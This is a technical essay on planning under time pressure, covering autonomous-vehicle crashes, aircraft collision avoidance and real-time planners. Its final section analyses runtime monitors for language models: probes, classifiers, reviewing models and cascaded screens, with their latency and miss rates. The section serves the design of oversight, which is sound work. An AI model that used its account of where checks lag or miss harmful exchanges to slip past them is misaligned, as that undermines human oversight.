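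A tracker can use that evidence if it has a model for a vehicle that travels at an angle. If that model starts with a probability of only 0.1%, and each scan is three times as likely under it as under ordinary driving, its probability rises to 69% after seven scans, or 0.7 s at ten scans a second. Successive errors are rarely independent, so the probability would rise more slowly in practice. Without such a model, no number of scans would help, which was Horvitz's point about hypotheses missing from the list.

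Waymo began updating its 444 affected cars nine days later. A warning about the first collision could have protected the second car, but nothing in the filing suggests that the second car received one.

### The pedestrian under the Cruise car

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) released a partly redacted root-cause analysis that it had commissioned from Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, used that analysis and an accompanying law firm's report to build a detailed timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

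| Seconds before the Cruise car hit her | Event | Cruise car's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | She enters the crosswalk | 5.5 |
| 5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 |
| 4.8 | Her predicted path and the Nissan's are consistent with a collision | About 15 |
| 2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 |
| 0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 m ahead | 18.4 |
| 0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 |
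| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 |

The car accelerated while the pedestrian was still in its lane because the software predicted, correctly, that she would be gone by the time the car arrived. Koopman objects that speeding up toward a pedestrian leaves less time to deal with surprises, however confident the prediction.

The software then predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan and compared each with the Cruise car's own path. Its main omission was not checking whether the woman and the Nissan might collide. This check would have taken little computation, since even 20 road users form only 190 pairs. The chance of a crash in the next lane was reason enough to slow down, even without predicting where she would land.

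Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might have been unable to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that braking 0.78 s before impact would have prevented contact. At that moment, the Cruise car was about 23 m from where it later hit her, and it needed less than 7 m to stop. Exponent's view that a human driver would probably have hit her too is more plausible, because people typically take 2 to 3 s to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

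What happened after the impact was worse, and an attentive human driver would have avoided it. Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly by where on the car the impact occurred. The car would make an emergency stop after a frontal impact but pull over out of traffic after a side impact. The software worked out the point of impact from its latest tracking data. The woman was so close to the bumper that the lidar sensors used for this could detect only her raised leg, which pointed toward the next lane, so the software wrongly registered a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but a map error led the software to keep looking for a place to pull over.

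The car stood still for less than a tenth of a second before it moved off and reached 7.7 mph. It stopped again only because the software detected a mismatch in wheel rotation caused by the woman's body. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already moving again.

Once the car had stopped, it had no deadline to meet. If blocking the lane for a few minutes has a loss of 10 and driving off with a person underneath has a loss of 10,000, the car should stay where it is when the chance that someone is underneath exceeds 0.1%. The software had recently tracked a pedestrian a few feet away, lost her, and then registered an impact with something that was not a vehicle. Any reasonable estimate from that evidence would be far above 0.1%.

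Koopman suggests that the design may have been a response to public criticism of Cruise cars for stopping and blocking traffic. If so, the cause resembles the fear of false alarms in driver assistance.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to update their collision-detection software. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) on the dragging states that with the update, the car would have stayed where it was. The update does not address the earlier failure to consider a crash between two other road users.

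A similar fault appeared at Zoox 19 months after the Cruise crash. On May 8, 2025, an e-scooter rider hit a stationary Zoox in San Francisco and fell beside it. The car then began to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that at very low speeds the software could lose track of a person lying right next to the car, and the car could drive off. Zoox updated its cars within two weeks. Both companies' cars could move after losing track of a person, even though someone on the ground beside a car is unlikely to have gone anywhere.

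### A child between stopped cars

Some hazards are impossible to track because no sensor can detect them yet. On January 23, 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite lane and ran across the road between that car and the large SUV ahead of it. The Waymo was traveling at 17 mph and braked before hitting her, causing minor injuries.

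The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. There was also plenty of evidence that a child might step out. It was drop-off time, cars were queuing beside the school, and the Waymo had just dropped off a passenger there.

A car's speed past such a queue implies a probability that someone will step out. Let d be the length of the queue, v the car's speed, c the loss from each second of delay, and p the probability that someone steps out too close for the car to avoid. If the harm from a collision is k·v², so that it grows with the square of the speed, then

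expected loss = c·d/v + p·k·v²

Driving faster reduces the first term and increases the second. The best speed is the one at which a small change in speed makes no difference to the total, which happens when

p = c·d / (2·k·v³)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a minute of delay costs $1, the queue is 30 m long, and a collision at 17 mph does $50,000 of harm on average. Then 17 mph is the best speed only if someone steps out about once in 1.5 million such queues. Choosing 10 mph implies a probability of about one in 310,000. If the true probability is one in 100,000, the car should go at about 7 mph. The implied probability is inversely proportional to the cube of the speed, so halving the speed implies a probability eight times as high.

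The software may never calculate p. It could set the car's speed using the posted limit, a rule about schools, or a network trained on human driving. But any speed it sets implies a judgment about p, and a speed that suits an empty street at night is too high outside a school in the morning.

Waymo said after the crash that its car had slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. If both braked at 8 m/s², the car responded about a quarter of a second sooner than the modeled driver. When a hazard appears this suddenly, shortening the delay between sensors and brakes clearly helps.

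The weakness of the comparison is that it assumes the hypothetical human driver is also going 17 mph. A careful driver might have slowed down before the girl appeared, and slowing slightly would have been enough to avoid hitting her. A car that has braked from 17 to 6 mph needs less than half a meter more to stop. At 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left, the taxi would have stopped before reaching her if she had appeared at the same distance.

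The Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* reports that NHTSA is examining whether the Waymo car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

### Closed freeway lanes

On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. The department called the driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard", and Waymo then paused them nationwide. Waymo had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo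 pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

Waymo's cars had also driven into construction zones in May, and the November incidents happened after the corrective measures that followed. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall over cars that passed ramp-closure signs. A fix can work for the situations that prompted it but miss others that a person would consider the same, such as a closed lane instead of a closed ramp.

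Later in November, Waymo issued two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of cars at 4,488. According to Waymo, as quoted in The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, a car may enter a closed lane and "continue driving" in it. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from this and was still working on a remedy.

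The public explanations don't establish whether the software failed to recognize the cones and signs or recognized them but misinterpreted them. Either way, a car that continues along a closed lane keeps receiving evidence that something is wrong. Even a modest probability that the lane is closed would usually justify slowing down and leaving it, because workers may be on foot ahead.

### What the records reveal about computing time

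None of these sources blames a slow computer, but most don't discuss computing time at all.

| Case | Time available to correct the error | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, left turn | Not stated | Not mentioned |
| Cruise, articulated bus | At most a few seconds | Not mentioned |
| Cruise, before hitting the pedestrian | About 4 s from the first predicted conflict | Timeline given, but no breakdown of the delay |
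| Cruise, after hitting the pedestrian | No deadline, since the car had stopped | Not mentioned |
| Waymo, towed pickup | Not stated | Not mentioned |
| Zoox, car in driveway | Not stated | Not mentioned |
| Zoox, fallen scooter rider | No deadline, since the car had stopped | Not mentioned |
| Waymo, Santa Monica | Not yet published | Not mentioned in the preliminary findings |
| Waymo, closed lanes | Not stated | Not mentioned in the regulator's published reasons |

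Only the Cruise pedestrian case has a timeline detailed enough to test the idea. The software commanded braking 0.53 s after the woman landed in the lane. Koopman notes that a program called the collision checker predicted the impact 0.41 s before it happened. The braking command came 0.16 s after that prediction, and removing this delay would have cut the impact speed by about 3 mph. Most of the 0.53 s passed before the checker predicted the impact, while the software repeatedly lost and regained track of her.

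Exponent found no failures in the car's computer hardware, but working hardware can still be too slow to run a better tracker. Computing speed may also have been a limit in the other cases. For example, engineers might have chosen a simple model of how buses bend because a more detailed one took too long to run.

### Waymo's overall safety record

These failures occurred in a small part of the taxis' total driving. By February 2024, Waymo's cars had covered more than 10 million miles without a driver. Waymo wrote then that, according to its own research, the cars had significantly lower rates of injury crashes and police-reported crashes than human drivers in the same cities.

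Over enough miles, a large difference in crash rates is unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose a fleet drives 270 million miles, and human drivers would have had four injury crashes per million miles, or about 1,080 in total. If the fleet has 82% fewer, it has about 194, and random variation in that number would change the 82% figure by only about three percentage points either way. The choice of which human drivers to compare the fleet with could change it more.

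If Waymo's research is right, its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, despite any shortcuts the software takes. This result doesn't show whether the software preserves probabilities or whether other advantages, such as better sensors, faster reactions and never being drunk or distracted, make up for losing them. The research also covers only Waymo, so its findings may not apply to Zoox or to Cruise's former fleet.

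An average over all driving can hide a weakness in one kind of driving. If 5% of the example fleet's expected injury crashes were on freeways and the fleet was no safer than human drivers there, an 86% reduction everywhere else would still give an 82% reduction overall. A count of injury crashes also leaves out failures that injure nobody. The incidents involving the towed pickup and the closed freeway lanes would not count, although a car that enters a construction zone could easily kill someone.

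Even a long driving record may not include a very rare failure. Before the dragging, Cruise had driven more than 5 million miles without injuring a pedestrian. It later estimated that the fault in its collision software could lead to a crash with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of driving 5 million miles without such a crash was at least 60%.

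## Methods that keep uncertainty within the deadline

A deadline limits only the work that a system does after its sensor data arrive. Designers can do much of the calculation beforehand, spread it over many processors, restrict it to the possible futures that could change the decision, or give the system more time. The best-tested example of calculating in advance comes from aviation.

### Calculating the answers in advance

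Since the 1990s, large airliners have carried TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets dangerously close. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines, assumes that the pilot will respond after five seconds, and picks the gentlest maneuver that gives enough vertical separation. It therefore plans for only one possible future, and it gives no instruction if its estimate of the other aircraft's track is very uncertain. Even so, simulations suggest that it cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both do and both crews comply.

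In 2002, two airliners collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was telling them to climb. TCAS told the other aircraft to descend as well. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that reversing that second instruction would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not allow for it. TCAS also gives many needless alerts. In some situations, more than 80% of its alerts occur during normal procedures with no risk of collision.

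Its successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table of penalties. For climbing and descending, the table describes an encounter by five quantities: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous instruction, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. Collisions have a very high penalty, while alerts and changes to an earlier instruction have small ones. The model treats the other aircraft's accelerations and the pilot's response time as random, so it includes a small chance that the crew ignores an instruction.

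A method called dynamic programming fills in the table, starting at the moment of possible collision and working backward:

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) · min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Here C(s, a) is the immediate cost of instruction a in state s, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities T. The last factor is the cost of the best instruction in each next state, which the method has already calculated. The calculation covers all possible sequences of events without listing them. Kochenderfer and colleagues reported that an early version had up to 10 million states, took about 10 minutes to compute on one thread of a desktop computer, and filled about 300 MB.

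In flight, the system updates its belief about the encounter once a second, averages the table's costs over that belief, and picks the instruction with the lowest average cost. For example, if another aircraft is at almost the same altitude, and the belief is 51% that it will pass above and 49% that it will pass below, the average gives the two outcomes nearly equal weight.

| Instruction | Cost if it passes above | Cost if it passes below | Average cost |
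|---|---|---|---|
| Descend | 5 | 100 | 51.6 |
| Climb | 100 | 5 | 53.5 |
| Wait one second | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Acting on the most likely state would mean descending, which carries more than six times the penalty of waiting. Waiting is the best choice until the belief in one side reaches about 97%. The real table also delays some alerts when the aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, which surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years.

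This lookup is the QMDP shortcut, which does less harm here than in the case of the parked van. New measurements arrive every second whether the pilot climbs, descends or does neither, so the pilot rarely has a reason to maneuver for a better view.

### How well the table performs

In the 2012 simulations, ACAS X had a 47% lower collision risk than TCAS and gave 40% fewer alerts. But it gave 38% more alerts when aircraft were landing on parallel runways, because its designers had not included such approaches in the model. More computing time in flight would not have corrected this.

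EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, compared TCAS with ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, in its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022). It simulated close encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. ACAS Xa was 16% to 24% safer when pilots followed instructions and about 47% safer when one pilot did not. It also gave about 60% fewer instructions to maneuver.

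ACAS Xa did worse than TCAS in a few areas. It was slightly less safe between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. It gave an instruction in 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS. The missing instructions all involved aircraft converging very slowly, and the simulations showed no harm to safety.

ACAS X has been slow to replace TCAS. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), the American standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018. FlightGlobal reports that European law has allowed large aircraft to carry either system since March 10, 2025. Bianco writes in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit* that ACAS Xa is now flying on airliners and replaces TCAS as airlines renew their electronics. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) counts at least 25,000 aircraft with TCAS, so both systems will be in use for years.

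### Compressing the table

Tables grow quickly as designers add detail. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes the version for drones, which can also tell an aircraft to turn. Its table for turns has an entry for each combination of six measured quantities, the previous instruction and the next instruction, with five possible instructions. With 10 values for each measured quantity, the table has 25 million entries and takes up 100 MB at four bytes each. Using 20 values increases this to 1.6 billion entries and 6.4 GB.

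Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table using far less memory. The network only approximates the table's costs, so its instruction may differ from the table's when two costs are close. Engineers can compare the network with the table at every entry, and verification tools can prove some properties for all the values between entries. For example, they can prove that the network never outputs an instruction to descend when both aircraft are in level flight and the other aircraft is below.

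Bianco writes that onboard systems already use such networks. Katz and colleagues, some of whom helped to design ACAS X, describe the networks as recent research. Their account is probably more reliable.

### Why a city street is harder

Most aircraft encounters involve only one other aircraft, but on a street, three nearby vehicles can have the 10¹⁸ possible states calculated earlier. A table covering those states would take up 30 billion gigabytes at the 30 bytes per state of the early ACAS X table. The designers would also need different tables for different road layouts, because a maneuver that is safe on an open road may be impossible next to a wall.

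When ACAS X faces several aircraft, it looks up the expected losses for each one separately and picks the instruction whose largest loss is smallest. A car could do the same, but the method ignores how risks add up. Suppose one maneuver has an expected loss of 10 from each of five pedestrians, and another has a loss of 12 from one pedestrian and none from the rest. The rule picks the first because 10 is less than 12, even though its total loss is 50 and the second's is 12.

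Aircraft are also easier to model. They carry transponders, radio devices that answer signals from other aircraft by reporting identity and altitude, so the software does not have to work out whether a shape is a person or a plastic sheet. The designers of ACAS X also had nine months of radar tracks, covering much of the continental United States, to estimate how aircraft move near each other. A pedestrian's next step is harder to predict because it depends on things that are not reported to the car, such as whether the pedestrian has noticed it.

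### Calculating many futures at once

Nobody can store an answer for every street scene, so a car has to do at least part of its planning while driving. It can fit more planning into each cycle by running many calculations in parallel, as Jin and colleagues' planner, Vec-QMDP, does on an ordinary processor.

The planner considers nine maneuvers, which combine three paths, such as staying in the lane or changing lanes, with a shift of one meter to the left, one meter to the right, or none. Each maneuver lasts two seconds, so four in a row cover the planner's eight-second horizon. In the tests, the planner sampled 64 futures and gave eight to each of eight processor threads. Each thread used instructions that apply the same operation to eight numbers at once, so it could advance its eight futures together.

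The QMDP assumption makes this division easy because the 64 searches don't need to exchange information after the first maneuver. Other road users cannot respond to the car in the search, since their paths are fixed when it starts.

Vec-QMDP built 227 to 1,073 times as many search-tree branches per millisecond as Hi-Drive, an earlier planner that works through possible futures one at a time. The advantage was largest in dense traffic, which slowed Hi-Drive sharply. The difference in total planning time was smaller. Vec-QMDP took 14 ms, while Hi-Drive took 503 ms, about 36 times as long.

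On the nuPlan driving simulator, the planner's scores stopped improving after about 14 ms of planning time, well within the usual 100 ms cycle. Generating the predictions took roughly another 51 ms, for a total of about 65 ms excluding perception. The tests used a server processor. Jin and colleagues cite earlier results suggesting that a vehicle chip would be about 2.2 times slower, which would increase planning time to about 31 ms.

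The level scores show that further searching changes the answer little, but the answer still depends on the planner's assumptions. Even with ten times as long to search, the planner would assign no value to looking around the parked van. The spare milliseconds might be better used to model how other drivers react or to plan for future observations.

Rewarding maneuvers that reduce uncertainty is a partial fix that takes little computation. Jin and colleagues tried this on a standard test in which a robot has to find out which rocks are valuable. With the reward, their planner scored 16.8 in 4.2 ms per step, while DESPOT, which plans for future observations, scored 13.4 in 661 ms. In the van example, a bonus of more than 3 units for looking would be enough to make the QMDP planner move.

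The drawback is that the reward depends on how uncertain something is, whether or not it matters. Measured in bits, settling a 50/50 question earns about twice as much as settling the 90/10 question of whether the lane is clear. A car could therefore earn a larger bonus for finding out which of two shops a pedestrian is heading for than for checking the lane, even if the pedestrian's destination wouldn't affect the car's route.

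### Planning for future observations in parallel

DESPOT limits the search by sampling futures and branching only on observations that occur in at least one of them. With 64 futures, nine actions and four steps, its tree has at most about 420,000 leaves, the same as for QMDP. But the planner has to choose the same action for any futures that have produced identical observations so far, because the car cannot tell them apart. The searches through different futures therefore depend on each other, which makes them harder to run in parallel.

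*HyP-DESPOT* (2018) describes a version of DESPOT that searches the tree on several processor cores and runs the simulations on a graphics processor. It was much faster than the original, but communication between threads and uneven workloads limited the speedup. On nuPlan it took 259 ms, which is about half as long as Hi-Drive but still too long for a 100 ms cycle.

*Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati, 2025) describes VOPP, a planner that runs entirely on a graphics processor and reduces the need for coordination between simulations. Most planners decide which branch to simulate next by comparing the results so far, so each simulation has to wait for earlier ones. VOPP picks branches at random, favoring those that look better, so it can run up to 60,000 simulations at once and then update each level of the tree in one operation.

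They tested it on two tasks. In the first, a robot crosses a map without knowing where some of the obstacles are or which of two gates is open. In the second, two robots use a noisy sensor to find good rocks. The table gives the average reward on the map task and then the rock task, for three amounts of planning time per step.

| Planner | 10 ms | 100 ms | 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DESPOT | 0.3 / 10.4 | 2.2 / 19.1 | 8.7 / 20.9 |
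| HyP-DESPOT | 3.1 / 14.3 | 5.7 / 22.3 | 9.3 / 47.9 |
| VOPP | 8.8 / 31.1 | 11.7 / 53.3 | 11.9 / 58.8 |

In both tasks, VOPP did better with 100 ms than the others did with one second. This is strong evidence that a planner can account for future observations within a car's usual planning cycle, at least in a simple world.

Hoerger and colleagues also simulated a problem closer to traffic than a grid of squares, in which a robot crosses a hall with 300 people, some of whom move toward it and some away. The robot inferred each person's type from their movements and reached the far side in every trial. But it had one second to plan each step, and when everyone was the type that moves toward it, it bumped into an average of 0.8 people per crossing, which would be unacceptable for a car.

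VOPP also needs a fixed set of possible observations if the sensors give continuous readings. Engineers have to choose this set beforehand, and the planner cannot account for distinctions they leave out. Jin and colleagues object that graphics processors slow down when different futures need different calculations. If the car yields in one future and overtakes in another, the processor may have to compute the two cases in turn. Neither team compared VOPP with Vec-QMDP on driving, so it is unclear how much this slowdown matters. *VOiLA* (2026) continues the work on VOPP with models learned from data.

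### Planning only the branches that matter

A planner can also save time by preparing for just a few important possibilities. Contingency planning gives the car one shared plan for the next moment and a separate continuation for each future that would call for a different response:

min over u₀ of [ C₀(u₀) + Σ pᵢ · min over uᵢ of Cᵢ(u₀, uᵢ) ]

Here u₀ is the shared part, pᵢ is the probability of future i, and uᵢ is the continuation for that future. The car carries out the shared part while it determines which future is occurring.

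In the earlier side-road example, holding speed and braking only if necessary had an expected penalty of 1.6, against 5 for braking immediately. That assumed the other driver's intention would be clear within a second. If it might not be, the planner needs a third branch, in which the intention is still unclear and the car brakes to be safe, for a penalty of 8. Holding speed is then better only if the chance of the intention becoming clear within the second is above about 47%.

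Leaving road users out of the plan reduces computation the most. Twenty road users with two possible intentions each have about a million combinations. If only three of them could affect the car over the next few seconds, the planner has just eight combinations to consider. But the ignored risks can add up. If each of the other 17 has a 0.1% chance of moving into the car's path, the planner has discarded a combined risk of about 1.7%, close to the 2% at which the car on the dark road should brake. A safer method is to treat the 17 as one combined risk that makes the car drive a little slower, without planning a separate response to each.

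### Training a network to give the answer

A neural network can learn to imitate a slow planner or a human driver and then produce a plan directly. Tesla's 2022 system used such a network only to suggest paths, which the rest of the software checked, so a bad suggestion wasted little more than the time spent checking it.

A network that does all the planning is not necessarily fast. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, Diffusion Planner took 80 ms without its refinement step, while Vec-QMDP took 65 ms, including its predictions. Diffusion Planner also scored lower in the hard nuPlan scenes, with 75.3 against 82.8 when the other vehicles replayed recorded movements and 68.8 against 84.2 when they reacted to the car.

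Engineers also have a harder time finding out what such a network has left out. They can check the compressed ACAS X table against the original, but nobody has a table of correct answers for city driving. If the network returns only a path, engineers can't tell from it how likely the network estimated a collision to be. Some networks can generate several paths for one scene, but the paths may differ only because human drivers choose different routes, and every path could still fail to account for the same pedestrian.

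Recent driving models can also explain their reasoning in words, but writing the explanation takes time, as Elluswamy noted about Tesla's network. If a language model took 5 ms to produce each token (a word or part of a word), a 40-token explanation would take 200 ms, and a car at 45 mph would travel about 4 m in that time. The network could choose a path first and explain it afterward, but then the explanation could not have influenced the choice.

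Words are also a poor record of probability. "The pedestrian may step out" is true whether the chance is 2% or 40%, but the car should drive at very different speeds in the two cases. Engineers could collect the scenes in which a model writes this sentence and count how often the pedestrian steps out. They could also edit a scene to make the pedestrian more or less likely to cross and see whether the planned speed changes. If it doesn't, engineers can learn little from the sentence about how the car will drive.

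Language models may be more useful for decisions with longer deadlines. For aircraft, Katz and colleagues mention current research on using them to monitor safety and support decisions. In a car, such a model could take a few seconds to work out from cones and signs that a lane is closed, while a faster planner kept avoiding obstacles.

### Slowing down to gain time

A car can extend its deadline by slowing down, because it then needs less distance to stop and takes longer to cover the distance that remains. An aircraft can hardly do this, and Katz and colleagues report that telling aircraft to change speed has little benefit close to a collision, though it may help earlier.

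If the nearest possible hazard is d meters away, the car's speed is v and its braking is b, the time left before it must start braking is

t = (d − v² / 2b) / v

The table assumes a hazard 40 m away and braking at 7 m/s². The last column shows the extra time needed to cover 200 m at each speed.

| Speed (mph) | Stopping distance (m) | Time to decide (s) | Extra travel time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
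| 45 | 28.9 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 35 | 17.5 | 1.44 | 2.8 |
| 25 | 8.9 | 2.78 | 8.0 |
| 15 | 3.2 | 5.49 | 19.9 |

Slowing from 45 to 35 mph delays the vehicle by less than three seconds and gives the software more than two and a half times as long to respond. At 45 mph, the average response of He and Shi's Autoware vehicle (0.52 s) would be only just in time, and the slowest (1.42 s) would be far too late. At 35 mph, even the slowest would be in time, but it would leave almost no time for the sensors and brakes.

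Slowing from 45 mph to 35 mph gains 0.89 s, while a processor fast enough to eliminate all of the average delay at 45 mph would gain only 0.52 s. Slowing down also allows time for new sensor readings, which a faster processor cannot supply.

But the car has to slow down before it can detect any hazard, so it needs an estimate of how likely one is. Driving at 15 mph everywhere would be safe for pedestrians, but it would be too slow to be useful as transport and dangerous on a freeway.

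### Adjusting the time budget

The same formula shows why a fixed time budget fits few situations. At 45 mph, a hazard 80 m away leaves 2.5 s to decide, and one 30 m away leaves 50 ms. A program that always takes 100 ms leaves most of the available time unused in the first case and finishes too late in the second. D3, a research system from 2022, was an early attempt to solve this problem. It let driving software change its deadlines while driving and gave programs a way to respond when they missed one.

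With a performance profile for each program, such a system could run a slow, accurate detector on an open road and a quick one when something is close. But the deadline depends on the distance to the hazard, which the software can measure only after processing the sensor data. It therefore has to set the detector's time limit from the previous scan, which doesn't show a child who has just run out from between two cars. A cautious system would base the limit on the distance to the nearest place where someone could appear, even if that place looks empty.

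Variable budgets also make testing harder. If five programs can each run in three modes, the car may switch among 243 combinations in the middle of a maneuver. Engineers can allow only a few thoroughly tested combinations, but these will fit each situation less well.

### Handing over to something simpler

If the planner runs out of time, a simpler controller can take over. Engineers should be able to verify the controller's rules, so that the car stays reasonably safe even if the planner is too complex to check. The handover has to happen while the controller can still keep the car safe. In the example at 45 mph, the car has 0.55 s before it must brake. If the brakes need 0.2 s to respond, the planner has 0.35 s to find a safe plan before the controller applies the brakes.

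ACAS X is a fallback system for avoiding collisions between aircraft. It acts only when airspace design and air traffic controllers have failed to keep aircraft apart, and its instructions then take priority over the controller's. A fallback like this can still use probabilities, since looking up a weighted average in a table takes very little time.

Verification can show that a controller follows its rules, but not that those rules cover every dangerous situation, so a fallback can work as designed and still not prevent a crash. In January 2025, a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C. Katz and colleagues write that TCAS performed as intended, and that the accident showed the need for a version of ACAS X for helicopters. In spring 2026, EUROCAE (2026), the European standards body for aviation equipment, asked for comments on a draft standard for one.

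The simplest fallback for a car is to stop, but this delays the traffic behind it. Suppose a lane carries 600 vehicles an hour and can clear a queue at 1,800 an hour. If a car blocks the lane for 30 seconds, the vehicles behind it lose about 2 minutes in total. If it blocks the lane for three minutes, they lose about 68 minutes. The total delay grows with the square of the stopping time because a longer stop makes the queue longer and each vehicle's wait longer.

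Assuming the school queue's values of $1 per minute of delay and $50,000 per collision, a 30-second stop is worthwhile if its chance of preventing a collision is above 0.004%. For a three-minute stop, the chance must be above 0.14%. Both thresholds would be higher if they included the risk of a crash from behind and the harm from blocking an ambulance.

Needless stops can also be frequent even if the handover rule is very accurate. If the rule wrongly triggers once in a million cycles, a car running ten cycles a second will stop about once every 28 hours of driving. Engineers can reduce the harm by having the car slow to 15 mph first and stop only if the planner does not recover. Pulling over keeps the lane clear, but the car must separately check for people nearby, as the Cruise crash in San Francisco showed.

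## Automated checks on AI models during use

Companies that run large language models also have to choose between quick judgments and thorough ones. Training makes a model refuse most harmful requests but not all, so developers add monitors, which are programs that check the model's inputs, outputs, internal activity or actions. A monitor that can reason at length is usually more accurate than a simple formula, but it takes longer and costs more to run.

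### Why checks have deadlines

A chatbot normally displays its reply while the model is still writing it. Suppose the model writes 50 tokens a second and a check takes two seconds. The system can either delay the text by two seconds or let the user see about 100 unchecked tokens.

This delay stays the same for any length of reply if the monitor can keep up with the model. The system can then display everything two seconds late, and the user notices only a later start. But if the monitor needs 1.2 seconds to check each second of text, it will be 12 seconds behind by the end of a one-minute reply.

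Delays from checks add up for agents, systems in which a language model carries out a task by running commands, editing files or visiting websites. Each action usually depends on the result of the previous one, so a two-second check on each of 1,000 actions adds about 33 minutes.

Every check also uses processors that could be serving other users. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every exchange with a comparably capable model could double the cost. A check that is fast enough for each user can therefore still be too expensive for a service with millions of users.

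### From probes to later review

The main options differ enormously in speed. The times in this table are rough and depend on the system.

| Check | What it examines | When it reports | What can happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | The model's internal activity | Within a few tokens | A few words appear |
| Small classifier | The text so far, in batches | Within about a second | A few sentences appear |
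| Reviewing model | The exchange or a proposed action | After seconds | A whole answer appears or an action runs, unless the system waits |
| Later review | Many conversations or actions | After minutes to days | The user has the answer, or the agent has finished |

A language model represents each token as long lists of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small formula, often a weighted sum, that turns these numbers into a score for how likely the exchange is to be harmful. It adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate model needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

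The probe has to score a reply before the model has finished it, and a single odd token can produce a high score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the score over 16 tokens during training and use a running average during deployment. This reduces false alarms, but a real alarm may then require several suspicious tokens in a row.

A small classifier is a separate language model trained to score text. A larger reviewing model can write out its reasoning before it decides, which helps when the same words could be harmless or harmful depending on context.

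Later review cannot undo an answer, but it can use evidence that did not exist when the model replied. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes automated systems that search for unsafe patterns across conversations. A company that finds such a pattern can close an account or improve its faster checks.

### Combining a fast check with a slow one

Suppose a screen takes 5 ms, catches 95% of harmful exchanges and flags 2% of all traffic. The flagged exchanges go to a reviewer, which takes 800 ms and confirms 90% of the harmful ones it receives. The average delay is 5 + 0.02 × 800 = 21 ms, and the two checks together catch 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of harmful exchanges.

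Some users wait much longer than the average. Most exchanges take 5 ms to check, but a flagged one takes 805 ms, so a biology teacher whose questions often trigger the screen will repeatedly get the longer wait. The screen and reviewer together also miss 14.5% of harmful exchanges. A perfect reviewer would reduce this to 5%, which is the share that the screen never passes on.

The reviewer may also receive less information than the screen had. Suppose one exchange in 1,000 is harmful, and out of a million exchanges the screen flags 20,000, of which 950 are harmful. Suppose the screen gives 1,000 of the flagged exchanges a high score and the rest a low one, and the reviewer wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless exchanges in each group.

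| Screen's score | Flagged | Harmful | Harmful but cleared by the reviewer | Harmless and cleared by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 700 | 70 | 297 |
| Low | 19,000 | 250 | 25 | About 18,560 |

If the screen passes on only a yes or no, the system can't tell the cleared exchanges apart, and it lets them all through because about 0.5% of them are harmful. If it has the scores, the system can calculate that a cleared exchange still has a 19% chance of being harmful if its score was high and a 0.13% chance if its score was low.

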